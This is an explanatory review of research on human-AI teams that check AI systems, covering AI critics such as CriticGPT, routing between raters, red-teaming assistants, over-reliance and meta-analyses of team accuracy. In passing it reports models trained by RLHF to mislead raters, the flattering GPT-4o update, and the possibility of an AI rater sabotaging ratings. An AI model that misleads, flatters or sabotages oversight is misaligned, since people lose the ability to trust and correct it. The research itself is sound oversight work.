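# How well human-AI teams scrutinise AI systems

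## What human-AI scrutiny of an AI system involves

In human-AI scrutiny, a team of at least one person and at least one other AI model checks an AI system. The model points out possible flaws, proposes tests, gathers evidence or drafts a report, and the person decides what counts as a fault. AI developers use such teams to clean training data and to test models before release. Auditors, newsrooms and academic reviewers have also tried them. Much of the research belongs to a field called scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

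In a typical case, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI gave contractors programming questions with the Python code that its model ChatGPT had written in reply, and asked them to write a review of each answer. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they took around fifty minutes per example. For some of the reviews, a second model, CriticGPT, had already quoted suspicious passages from the code and commented on each. One comment warned that a check meant to keep users inside a single folder would fail if someone gave another folder a similar name. Contractors often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them. Less often, they reworded one or added their own.

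Here, ChatGPT is the *target system*, the AI whose outputs or behaviour the team scrutinises. CriticGPT is an *AI critic*, a model that names and explains flaws in another model's output. In other settings, the AI helper does a different job, such as searching the web for evidence. The contractor is the *rater*, who decides whether an output is correct or acceptable. A model can also be the rater. Models in different roles can be closely related. OpenAI built CriticGPT and the ChatGPT versions in the study from the same starting model.

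### Where the pairing occurs

Some scrutiny happens while developers are still creating a system or the tests for it. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, describe a Microsoft method for building test sets in finance. For each query, finance professionals compared three model-written business briefs, picked the best and wrote down what would improve it. The task was designed to take under five minutes. A language model used the 3,853 critiques from 411 professionals to revise the briefs and to write rubrics for scoring later models. In a blind comparison, 100 other professionals rated the revised briefs above the ones the first group had picked. Because the original briefs were also model-written, the comparison doesn't show how the revised briefs would compare with ones that experts write from scratch.

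Other projects put the steps in a different order. For *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models support second-language teaching, models draft the tasks, criteria and reference answers, experts revise them, and a separate expert approves the result. For the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests whether AI agents learn from experience, more than 50 professionals wrote tasks from their own jobs, then an AI agent audited the drafts and human reviewers made the final check. The 120 published tasks passed both the audit and the human review.

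The narrowest way to scrutinise an existing AI system is to check single outputs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters verified sentences written by Google DeepMind's Gemini models, at the company's request and with the help of an AI that searches the web. Auditors look for patterns of behaviour across many inputs. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), people probed a shopping assistant for failures such as dangerous advice and invented product details. Peer review of AI research is less direct, since reviewers judge what a paper claims about a system and seldom the system itself.

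### How a missed error reaches the next model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, a model writes several answers to a prompt, raters compare them, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The rater can also be an AI. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes pipelines in which an AI judge's choice between two responses becomes the training signal for another model. A wrong verdict can then both let a faulty answer pass and train the next model to produce more like it.

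The original argument for AI critics, given in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), was that people cannot spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so a model trained on their approval may learn to write answers that look good but contain the errors people overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that such training did produce misleading answers in question answering and programming, where software could check correctness without relying on human approval.

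Routine quality checks can miss errors in the data used to train AI systems. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Reward models, which learn to predict raters' preferences and are then used to steer training, showed no visible change in the standard metrics when trained on the bad labels. Outside such experiments, McAleese and colleagues used a critic to identify hundreds of errors in real ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless".

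A grading error can shape a model's habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The cause was an automated reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, it scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit spread to answers outside that personality, and some of the model's own outputs were then used in training as examples to imitate. By the time staff found the cause, with help from the company's coding agent Codex, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it came out with the same habit. The original error came from an automated reward, and no human-AI team had approved it, but an insecure coding pattern that a team fails to catch could spread in the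 same way.

### Four ways to divide the work

In OpenAI's code reviews, the AI criticises the code and a person makes the decision. The person still has to read every item, which is slow but lets them notice problems the critic left out. They may not do this often, since the contractors rarely added comments of their own.

*Routing* saves human time by sending each item to a person or the AI, whichever is more likely to judge it correctly. Jain and colleagues, who call this "hybridization", ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. If confidence was above a chosen threshold, the AI's verdict stood. People judged the other sentences. In their test, the combination did better than either people or the AI alone, but it depends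 on confidence tracking accuracy, because people never see the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

An AI can also help before there is any output to judge. In red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail, the AI proposes tests and the tester chooses among them. The tool built by Park and colleagues might suggest posing as a shopper who asks which supplements to buy in place of medication their mother cannot afford. The tester can send the suggested message, edit it or write a different one. Such suggestions help a tester who has few ideas, but they may also keep testers from exploring others.

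At the end of an audit, the AI drafts the findings and the person edits them. One study found that auditors sometimes leave out valid findings because writing reports is tedious, and an AI draft reduces that work. But a draft also makes it easy to submit a finding without thinking about it, and auditors in that study often accepted drafts with little change. Real workflows mix these arrangements. Park and colleagues leave some steps to people alone, such as reading the target's replies and deciding what to try next.

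### The case for pairing and the rubber-stamp worry

People who check alone get tired and often lack the knowledge the task needs. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors caught fewer bugs than the models did, and attributed most of the gap to shorter reviews, then to missing domain knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance), then to the difficulty of some bugs. Auditors also can't try more than a small fraction of what users might type into a chatbot.

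If AI raters do the whole job, they may make the same mistakes as the target. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model serving as judge compares an answer with the one it would have given, so if judge and target make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer correct. Judges in that study overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

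Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues estimate how much independent evidence a panel carries with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the judges err independently, ρ is zero and ten judges count as ten. For ten judges built from freely downloadable models ρ was 0.206, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, stronger models from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their ρ was 0.56. The three together were worth about 1.4 judges, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. They were still very accurate. The formula measures how little a second and third opinion add, and the argument for a human opinion is that people's mistakes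 should have other causes.

People can also notice problems that nobody has written a test for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the automated evaluations looked good and trial users liked the update, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. Human judgement is not always reliable, however, as a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably made the flattery worse.

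Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved, both of which would still hold if AI raters improved greatly. First, people are by definition the authority on what they want. Second, a sufficiently capable AI rater might sabotage the rating, so a person has to monitor it.

The opposing worry is that the person approves what the AI does without really checking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when a programming agent keeps asking permission and its users stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This proves little by itself, since most requests are probably safe, so the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request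 with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

People stopped only six commands that the automated check let through. Blocking every command that either the people or the check objected to would have raised the total stopped from 937 to just 943 out of 1,053. However, Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own files. They also saw only the requests, without a critic's reasons to consider. People's attention seems to vary with the type of request, since the agent's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

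### What a fair test needs

Testing whether a team finds more real faults than its members do requires an experiment with a known right answer. Researchers get one by having experts carefully label the outputs, by choosing tasks that software can mark, or by inserting a *planted error*, which is a deliberate fault. Each method has drawbacks. McAleese and colleagues used both planted bugs and bugs that raters had already caught in ordinary work. The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average, but they did not resemble the mistakes models naturally make. The other bugs were natural but too easy to find, since raters had already caught them once.

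The test also needs people working alone and AI working alone on the same items. The people-only score needs to be current, because raters improve with practice and a comparison with an old score would attribute that improvement to the assistant. Jain and colleagues ran the people-only arm again in two of their later rounds. In another, they compared assisted raters with unassisted ratings from the first round, and they concede that practice may have helped raise the assisted score. Researchers most often leave out the AI-only arm. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured effects from experiments on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of them included a measurement of the AI alone. Benchmark builders tend to leave out the team instead. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field mostly compares AI alone with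 people alone and should measure teams, including whether people rely on the AI to the right degree.

Finally, the researchers have to count both missed faults and *false alarms*, which are reported flaws that are not real. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are faulty. A rater who approves everything is right 90% of the time but misses all 10 faults, while a rater who flags everything catches all 10 but raises 90 false alarms. AI critics face a milder version of this trade-off, since a critique that makes more claims is more likely to identify the real bug but also more likely to include an invented one. Studies use different terms for these errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* uses "human false positive rate" to mean the share of wrong outputs that people accept as correct, which is a rate of missed faults.

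A study with all three arms gives scores for people alone (H), AI alone (A) and the team (T). *Augmentation* means that the team does better than people alone, T > H. *Complementarity* means that it does better than both, T > max(H, A). Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "synergy", as does *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). If people score 70, the AI 85 and the team 80, there is augmentation but not complementarity, and the AI alone would have given the most accurate verdicts. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, people who saw model-written critiques of model-written summaries found 50% more flaws than an unassisted control group, which is augmentation. This comparison cannot show whether the critiques alone would have done as well.

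*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's judgement when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues measure it by taking the items on which the assistant's verdict was wrong and checking whether assisted raters do worse on them than unassisted raters. Counting the wrong answers that person and AI have in common would overstate over-reliance, because a hard item can defeat both of them separately. The measure is somewhat crude, as they concede, because an assistant that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found the evidence that leads a careful rater to the right one. *Under-reliance* means staying wrong when the assistant had the right answer. A rater who ignores the assistant altogether will show plenty of under-reliance and no over-reliance.

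## When a team can do better than its best member

A team cannot beat its better member by averaging. If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 90%, tossing a coin between their verdicts makes the team right 80% of the time. To beat the AI, the team has to choose well when to follow the AI and when to follow the person. How hard it is to beat the better member depends on the task. In judging, the team must settle on one verdict per item, so it can end up with the wrong answer even when one member was right. In searching for faults, a fault that one member finds counts even if the other missed it.

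### Judging

Suppose the AI judges most items and the team routes a share s of them to people. Nothing changes on the items the AI keeps. On the others, human accuracy replaces AI accuracy, so

T = A + s × (h − a)

where T is the team's accuracy, A is the AI's accuracy over all items, and h and a are the accuracy of people and AI on the routed items only. Say an AI is right on 90% of all items but on only 60% of a difficult fifth. If people are right on 70% of that fifth, the team reaches 90 + 0.2 × (70 − 60) = 92%. People's accuracy on the other items doesn't enter the formula, so they could be much worse than the AI overall and still add two points. If they are right on only 55% of the difficult fifth, though, routing drags the team down to 89%.

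A perfect router would give the person exactly the items that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. The team's accuracy would then be the AI's accuracy plus those items' share of the total. Routing can't raise accuracy any further, because choosing between the AI's answer and the person's doesn't help when both are wrong.

Real teams can fall far short of this ceiling. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven clinical data sets. In one, twelve radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, saw a simulated AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 76.3% of the time, and the AI's were right 80.2% of the time. In another 14.4% of cases, the AI was wrong but the radiologist's first answer was right. The ceiling was therefore 94.6%, but the final answers were right 77.3%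 of the time.

The ceiling applies only when the team picks one of the two original answers. People sometimes reach the right answer after both they and the AI were wrong at first, perhaps because the AI's evidence makes them look again. This happened once in the 1,548 knee judgements, but 245 times in 10,580 judgements of colorectal lesions.

### Searching and filtering

The number of faults a team finds depends on how much its members' findings overlap, as well as on how many faults each member finds. Suppose a system has 100 real faults, and one searcher finds 60 of them and another finds 50. If their misses are independent, the second searcher finds half of the 40 faults that the first missed, and together they find 80. If the second finds only faults that the first also found, the total stays at 60. A searcher who found only 20 faults, all of them missed by the first, would also bring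 the total to 80.

A team can combine the faults its members find without deciding which member is better, so it can benefit more easily from searching together than from judging together. But false alarms add up too, and somebody has to remove them. Suppose an AI critic raises 10 flags, of which 6 are real. A person removes 3 of the 4 false flags and, by mistake, 1 real one. Five of the remaining 6 flags are real, so precision (the share of flags that are real) rises from 60% to 83%, though one real fault is lost. Removing four flags at random would on average leave precision at 60%, so the whole improvement comes from the person's ability to tell real flags from false ones.

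Whether the filtered list is better depends on how much harm a missed fault does. It is better for spelling mistakes but may not be for dangerous medical advice. Combining two people's searches can also add more faults than filtering loses. If the two searchers who found 80 faults between them then lost one in six, they would still have about 67, more than either found alone.

### Errors that differ

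Three conditions for success follow from this arithmetic. The members' errors have to differ, because otherwise the team can be no more accurate than its better member, and a second searcher adds nothing. For judging and filtering, the team also needs some signal of who is right on a given item, and a person has to act on that signal.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine the need for a person and an AI to make different errors. In the model, the person wants to use the AI's predictions without knowing exactly how good they are. If the AI's predictions carry some information about the truth, and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, a cautious adjustment of the person's estimate is guaranteed to improve it on average. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only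 when the AI is informative enough, and the person unreliable enough, to outweigh the error they share. The result concerns augmentation, because it compares the adjusted estimate with that of the person alone.

Byun and Wilder then measured real errors, using human forecasts and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data series, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. Part of the higher figure is probably due to the task, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. This would not happen when reviewing a program, because any bug is already there when the reviewer starts looking.

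Prompting the model to think differently made the correlation negative in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task. In that case, telling the model to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments moved the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The contrarian forecasts were less accurate than the model's ordinary ones, but adding them to the human forecasts cut the squared error by about 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary ones.

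A team has less room to improve on its best member when both members are already accurate. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit for teams that combine verdicts by confidence: the highest correlation between the members' errors at which the team can still outperform its best member. The limit is 0.8 if both members are right 80% of the time, and near zero if both are almost perfect. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only for members whose accuracy is close to chance.

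### A signal of who is right

Confidence, the obvious signal of which member to trust, works less well than one might hope. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) assumes that both members are calibrated, meaning that when a member gives predictions a 70% chance of being right, 70% of them are. It proves that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a verdict will in some situations do worse than the *less* accurate member, unless the rule practically always follows the same member. This applies both to averaging the probabilities and to trusting whoever is more confident.

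A team that trusts its more confident member can accept faulty answers even when both members are calibrated, because calibration describes how each member does on average, and the team needs to know how each does when they disagree. In an invented example, an AI is 90% sure that each of 100 answers is correct, and 90 are. A reviewer is 60% sure that each of 25 answers is faulty, and 15 are. Both are calibrated. Ten of the reviewer's 25 answers are also among the AI's 100, and those are the ten the AI got wrong. Because the AI is more confident, the team accepts all ten.

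The theorem is about guarantees, so a simple rule may still work well in most practical settings. To know that it will, a team needs either independent predictions or a labelled sample on which both members have given verdicts. Peng and colleagues allow one exception, in which one member decides by default and the other overrides only mistakes they are certain about. For example, a reviewer might open a cited web page and find that it says the opposite of what the AI reported. People may also use their own knowledge to decide when to defer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that "answer if I know, otherwise defer" may account for some of the gains in an earlier experiment.

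Campagner and colleagues work out how good the signal has to be when questions have two possible answers and the team always accepts a verdict that both members share. The team beats the AI only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements that the team settles in the person's favour. It beats the person only if the AI is right in more than half of those it settles in the AI's favour.

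It becomes harder for a team to beat its best member as the AI improves. A reviewer might overrule 70% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 5% of its right ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer corrects 7 verdicts in 100 and spoils 4.5, so the team is right 92.5% of the time. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 1.4 and spoils 4.9, so the team is right 94.5% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the better AI leaves far fewer wrong verdicts to correct and slightly more right ones to spoil.

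### A person who acts on the signal

People can also have useful information and combine it badly. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) treat the effect of AI help as the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge minus a penalty for using it poorly. Their main example of poor use is double-counting. If a reviewer and an AI have read the same source, the reviewer may mistake the AI's agreement for new evidence. If that source justifies moving from 50% to 80% confidence, counting it twice would take the reviewer to 94%.

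In this model, the effect of AI assistance depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. With little overlap, even a person who double-counts the shared information benefits from the AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, but a stronger one helps. With heavy overlap, an assisted person is never the best choice, so people should work alone until the AI is good enough to replace them. If AI keeps improving but people don't get better at using it, AI alone eventually performs best at every level of overlap.

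*Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who did not improve on average when they were given predictions from an AI that outperformed about three quarters of them. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement and double-counted evidence that both they and the AI had seen. Alex Moehring, one of the study's researchers, argues that a slightly weaker AI trained on information the person lacks can sometimes be a better partner. Kulveit and colleagues cite a related finding that the most accurate model can worsen a team's results because people struggle to predict its mistakes.

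People also need an incentive to check carefully. Gérard Cachon, an operations economist at Wharton, points out that as an AI improves, a careful review becomes less likely to catch anything, and an employer has to pay more to get one. If an employer pays a bonus for each error caught, and errors fall from one in ten items to one in a hundred, the bonus must be ten times as large to reward the same effort.

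Rejecting the AI's correct answers seems to have hurt teams more than accepting its wrong ones. In four of Campagner and colleagues' seven data sets, the team did worse than the AI alone, which the researchers call a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in those four, clinicians kept a wrong answer of their own against a correct AI 1,339 times, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 169 times. All of them had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

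### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of these ideas before generative AI became common. It is a meta-analysis that pools 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had scores for people alone, AI alone and the team. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

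Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever member was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The typical experiment therefore showed augmentation but not complementarity. Teams also did better than AI alone (g = 0.30), though the confidence interval just includes zero. Teams can do better on average than people alone and AI alone, yet still do worse than the better of the two in most experiments, because the better one is sometimes the person and sometimes the AI.

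Human-AI teams beat both people and the AI working alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one study, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In the same study, people scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this skill would have mattered a great deal.

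The clinical data sets divide in the same way. The ceilings below come from the published counts.

| Clinical task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% |
| Heart rhythms on ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
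| Gastrointestinal bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| Inflammatory bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The human-AI team did better than both of its members in the three tasks where people alone did better than the AI alone, and in none of the others. The largest gain, on X-rays, comes from a study with only seven orthopaedists and twelve images. Most of the other studies used simulated AI.

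Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did worse than their better member when people chose among options or gave a number (g = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 effects and the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Scrutiny includes both kinds, such as deciding whether to accept an answer and writing a test prompt.

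The meta-analysis has clear limits as evidence about scrutiny. Few of its tasks involved checking an AI system's output, and most required one verdict per item, so it provides little evidence about searches in which team members can combine what they find. Its AI systems are also old. The overall loss comes mainly from experiments from 2020 and 2021 (g = −0.56 and −0.47) and, as Recchia and colleagues note, disappears in those from 2022 and 2023. The loss was also much larger with simple statistical models (g = −0.59) than with deep learning (g = −0.02).

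Newer AI has not removed the problem, however. *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The shortfall was estimated from the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone, and these may not be typical. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

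AI agents did nearly all the work of *AutoAnalysis*, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. A model from a different company checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include after a full reading, and found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples, so errors could remain.

*AutoAnalysis* found that people and AI working alone performed about equally well on creation tasks. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a separate meta-analysis, also found that their creative performance was similar on average. If people and AI have different ideas, a team could outperform both, but similar scores don't show that it will.

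Dividing the work looks more promising than having both sides judge the same item. In the 2024 collection, only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. One trained a model to classify images and to estimate how well a person would do on each. The model kept the images on which it estimated that it would do better and passed the rest to a person. The team scored 84%, against 75% for the AI and 67% for people, which fits the argument that a team needs data on both members. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over people alone and better results relative to the stronger member. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. These comparisons are exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work also differed from the others in other respects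 and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

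## Experiments with AI critics that point out flaws

In most of the pooled experiments, participants gave a single verdict on each item, whereas an AI critic helps people search for flaws. OpenAI tested such critics on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024.

### Critics for summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to critique summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In the main experiment, raters read a summary and wrote down every flaw they could find. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, and could adopt one with a click and then edit it. The summaries came from the model that wrote the critiques, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

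In one experiment, raters assisted by a model found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than raters working alone. Assisted raters found fault with 78% of the summaries, against 54% for unassisted raters. Most of the flaws they listed came directly from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. The 50% figure may therefore overstate the benefit, because a rater who accepts plausible but wrong critiques also ends up with a longer list.

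Writers planted a flaw in each deliberately misleading summary and judged whether each critique of it was valid. Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time, and unassisted raters 27%. The share of valid critiques was almost the same in both groups (71% and 73%), so the assisted raters' longer lists contained more real flaws, an average of 0.96 per summary against 0.62. Minor flaws accounted for the largest part of the increase, though raters also found more serious ones.

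The task was easy by later standards. OpenAI acknowledged that people need only about ten minutes to judge such a summary. Raters were also instructed to read only as much of the source text as they needed, which probably left more for the critic to add.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models were better at telling whether a summary was flawed than at explaining what was wrong with it, and this gap remained in larger models. A rater therefore can't assume that an answer is sound because a critic lists no flaws, since the model may be able to detect a flaw that it fails to describe.

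### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues (2024) needed ratings of critiques of ChatGPT's code. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better and could struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint was right. The study used code with planted bugs, which gave raters something definite to look for.

Contractors took answers from ChatGPT, edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs hard to find, they ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler.

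The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a problem that didn't exist. They also rated how concise it was and how good it was overall. When OpenAI later used such comparisons to evaluate the critics, contractors did not know the source of each critique and never rated their own.

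The rest of the training followed the RLHF recipe, with a reward model trained to predict the contractors' overall rankings. Critics that OpenAI trained without planted bugs did much worse in its automated tests. But the critic trained with planted bugs learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them.

### Completeness against false alarms

Because longer critiques catch more real bugs but also invent more, OpenAI built a search procedure that lets an operator choose how far to go in either direction. The procedure forces the critic to quote a passage from the code, so that it has to comment on it. It samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores, and forces each to quote another passage. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

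reward score + k × number of quoted passages

where k is set by the operator. If k is small, a critique has to win on its reward score. If k is large, a longer critique can win despite a lower score. OpenAI's standard setting gave about four comments per critique.

McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting was best for training a chatbot. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human feedback at each setting and train a model on it, which was too expensive.

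A later OpenAI team expressed the choice as a formula. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that succeeded CriticGPT. They want it to show a comment when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, or

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

where p is the chance that the comment is right, S is what catching the problem saves, V is the cost of checking the comment and F is the harm done by a false alarm. With invented costs of V = 1 and F = 2, a comment about a serious problem (S = 10) is worth showing if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. A comment about a small one (S = 3) needs more than 60%.

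Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss somewhat more bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. They made the opposite choice for the automated checks that help to train code-writing models, where false alarms do less harm because no developer has to read the comments.

### What CriticGPT found

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors did. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs that a rater had already caught.

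Contractors preferred a critique by a person working with CriticGPT to one by a person alone 60.4% of the time. This measures their preference, not the share of bugs caught or of correct verdicts. Such percentages are easy to misread. For example, The Decoder's *CriticGPT* reported, based on this figure, that people assess ChatGPT's code better in 60% of cases when they have the critic's help.

OpenAI ran the critic on the "flawless" ChatGPT training answers. Most of the tasks did not involve code, although the critic had been trained mainly on code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

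The gap between 24% and 6% combines two effects. The critic selected suspicious answers for a second look, and its comments may then have helped contractors see a fault, or led them to believe there was one. Contractors found no such serious problem in the other 76% of flagged answers, so using the critic this way still takes a lot of human time per error found.

In one experiment, which scored the contractors' own verdicts against software tests, the critic did not help significantly. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem passed the tests, without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because ChatGPT had made many attempts to produce each pair of solutions, whereas an early critic, without the search procedure, wrote a single critique of each.

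### Whether the team beat the critic

In the team condition, contractors edited a review that CriticGPT had drafted. Other contractors rated the edited reviews as much more complete than those of people working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. The edited reviews had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

McAleese and colleagues conclude that the human-AI team outperformed the AI critic alone. Jain and colleagues cite the same study as one in which the critic outperformed individual people but did not help the team outperform the critic alone.

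Which of them is right depends on what counts as performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic's long reviews are complete 80% of the time and contain a false alarm 50% of the time. Its short reviews are complete 65% of the time and contain a false alarm 30% of the time. If a team's reviews are complete 80% of the time and contain a false alarm 30% of the time, the critic can't match that combination at either length. But if only missed faults count, the team shows no gain, because the critic's long reviews are complete just as often.

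Contractors' overall preferences give some support to Jain and colleagues. The overall rating was meant to reflect accuracy, completeness and brevity. Contractors preferred the critic's reviews to those by people alone in 62.8% of comparisons, and the team's reviews in 60.4%. The difference is within the margin of error, and OpenAI's table of preference rates does not directly compare the critic with the team. Still, if contractors had cared a great deal about the false alarms that the team removed, the team should have scored higher than the critic.

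The team's advantage also rests on the less reliable ratings. Contractors agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug, but less on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. The safest conclusion is that the contractors removed some of the critic's false alarms without visibly reducing completeness, and added little of their own. Whether that is worth a person's time depends on V and F in Trębacz and colleagues' formula, since anyone who reads the critic's unfiltered list has to do the checking instead.

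The study also used mostly short code, none of which spanned several files, so the results may not carry over to bugs that depend on distant parts of a program. The contractors were typical of those who rate answers for ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues expect that some people could outperform the models. OpenAI also never trained a chatbot on the assisted reviews to see whether it wrote better code. Such training might not help, because a critic that makes the same mistakes every time could replace scattered human errors with consistent ones, which a model can learn to exploit.

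### Starting from the critic's list

In CriticGPT's team condition, contractors always saw the critic's comments first, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found other bugs on their own. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on this, although the code was not AI-written. The researchers planted quality issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs, in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by GPT-4 in another third.

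The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but found a median of 50% of the planted issues with or without its help. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If its misses had been independent of the developers', pooling their findings would have uncovered roughly 70%. But developers who had its help mostly looked where it had already commented. Their reviews covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone. The developers with GPT-4's help reported more issues overall, but the extra ones were of low severity.

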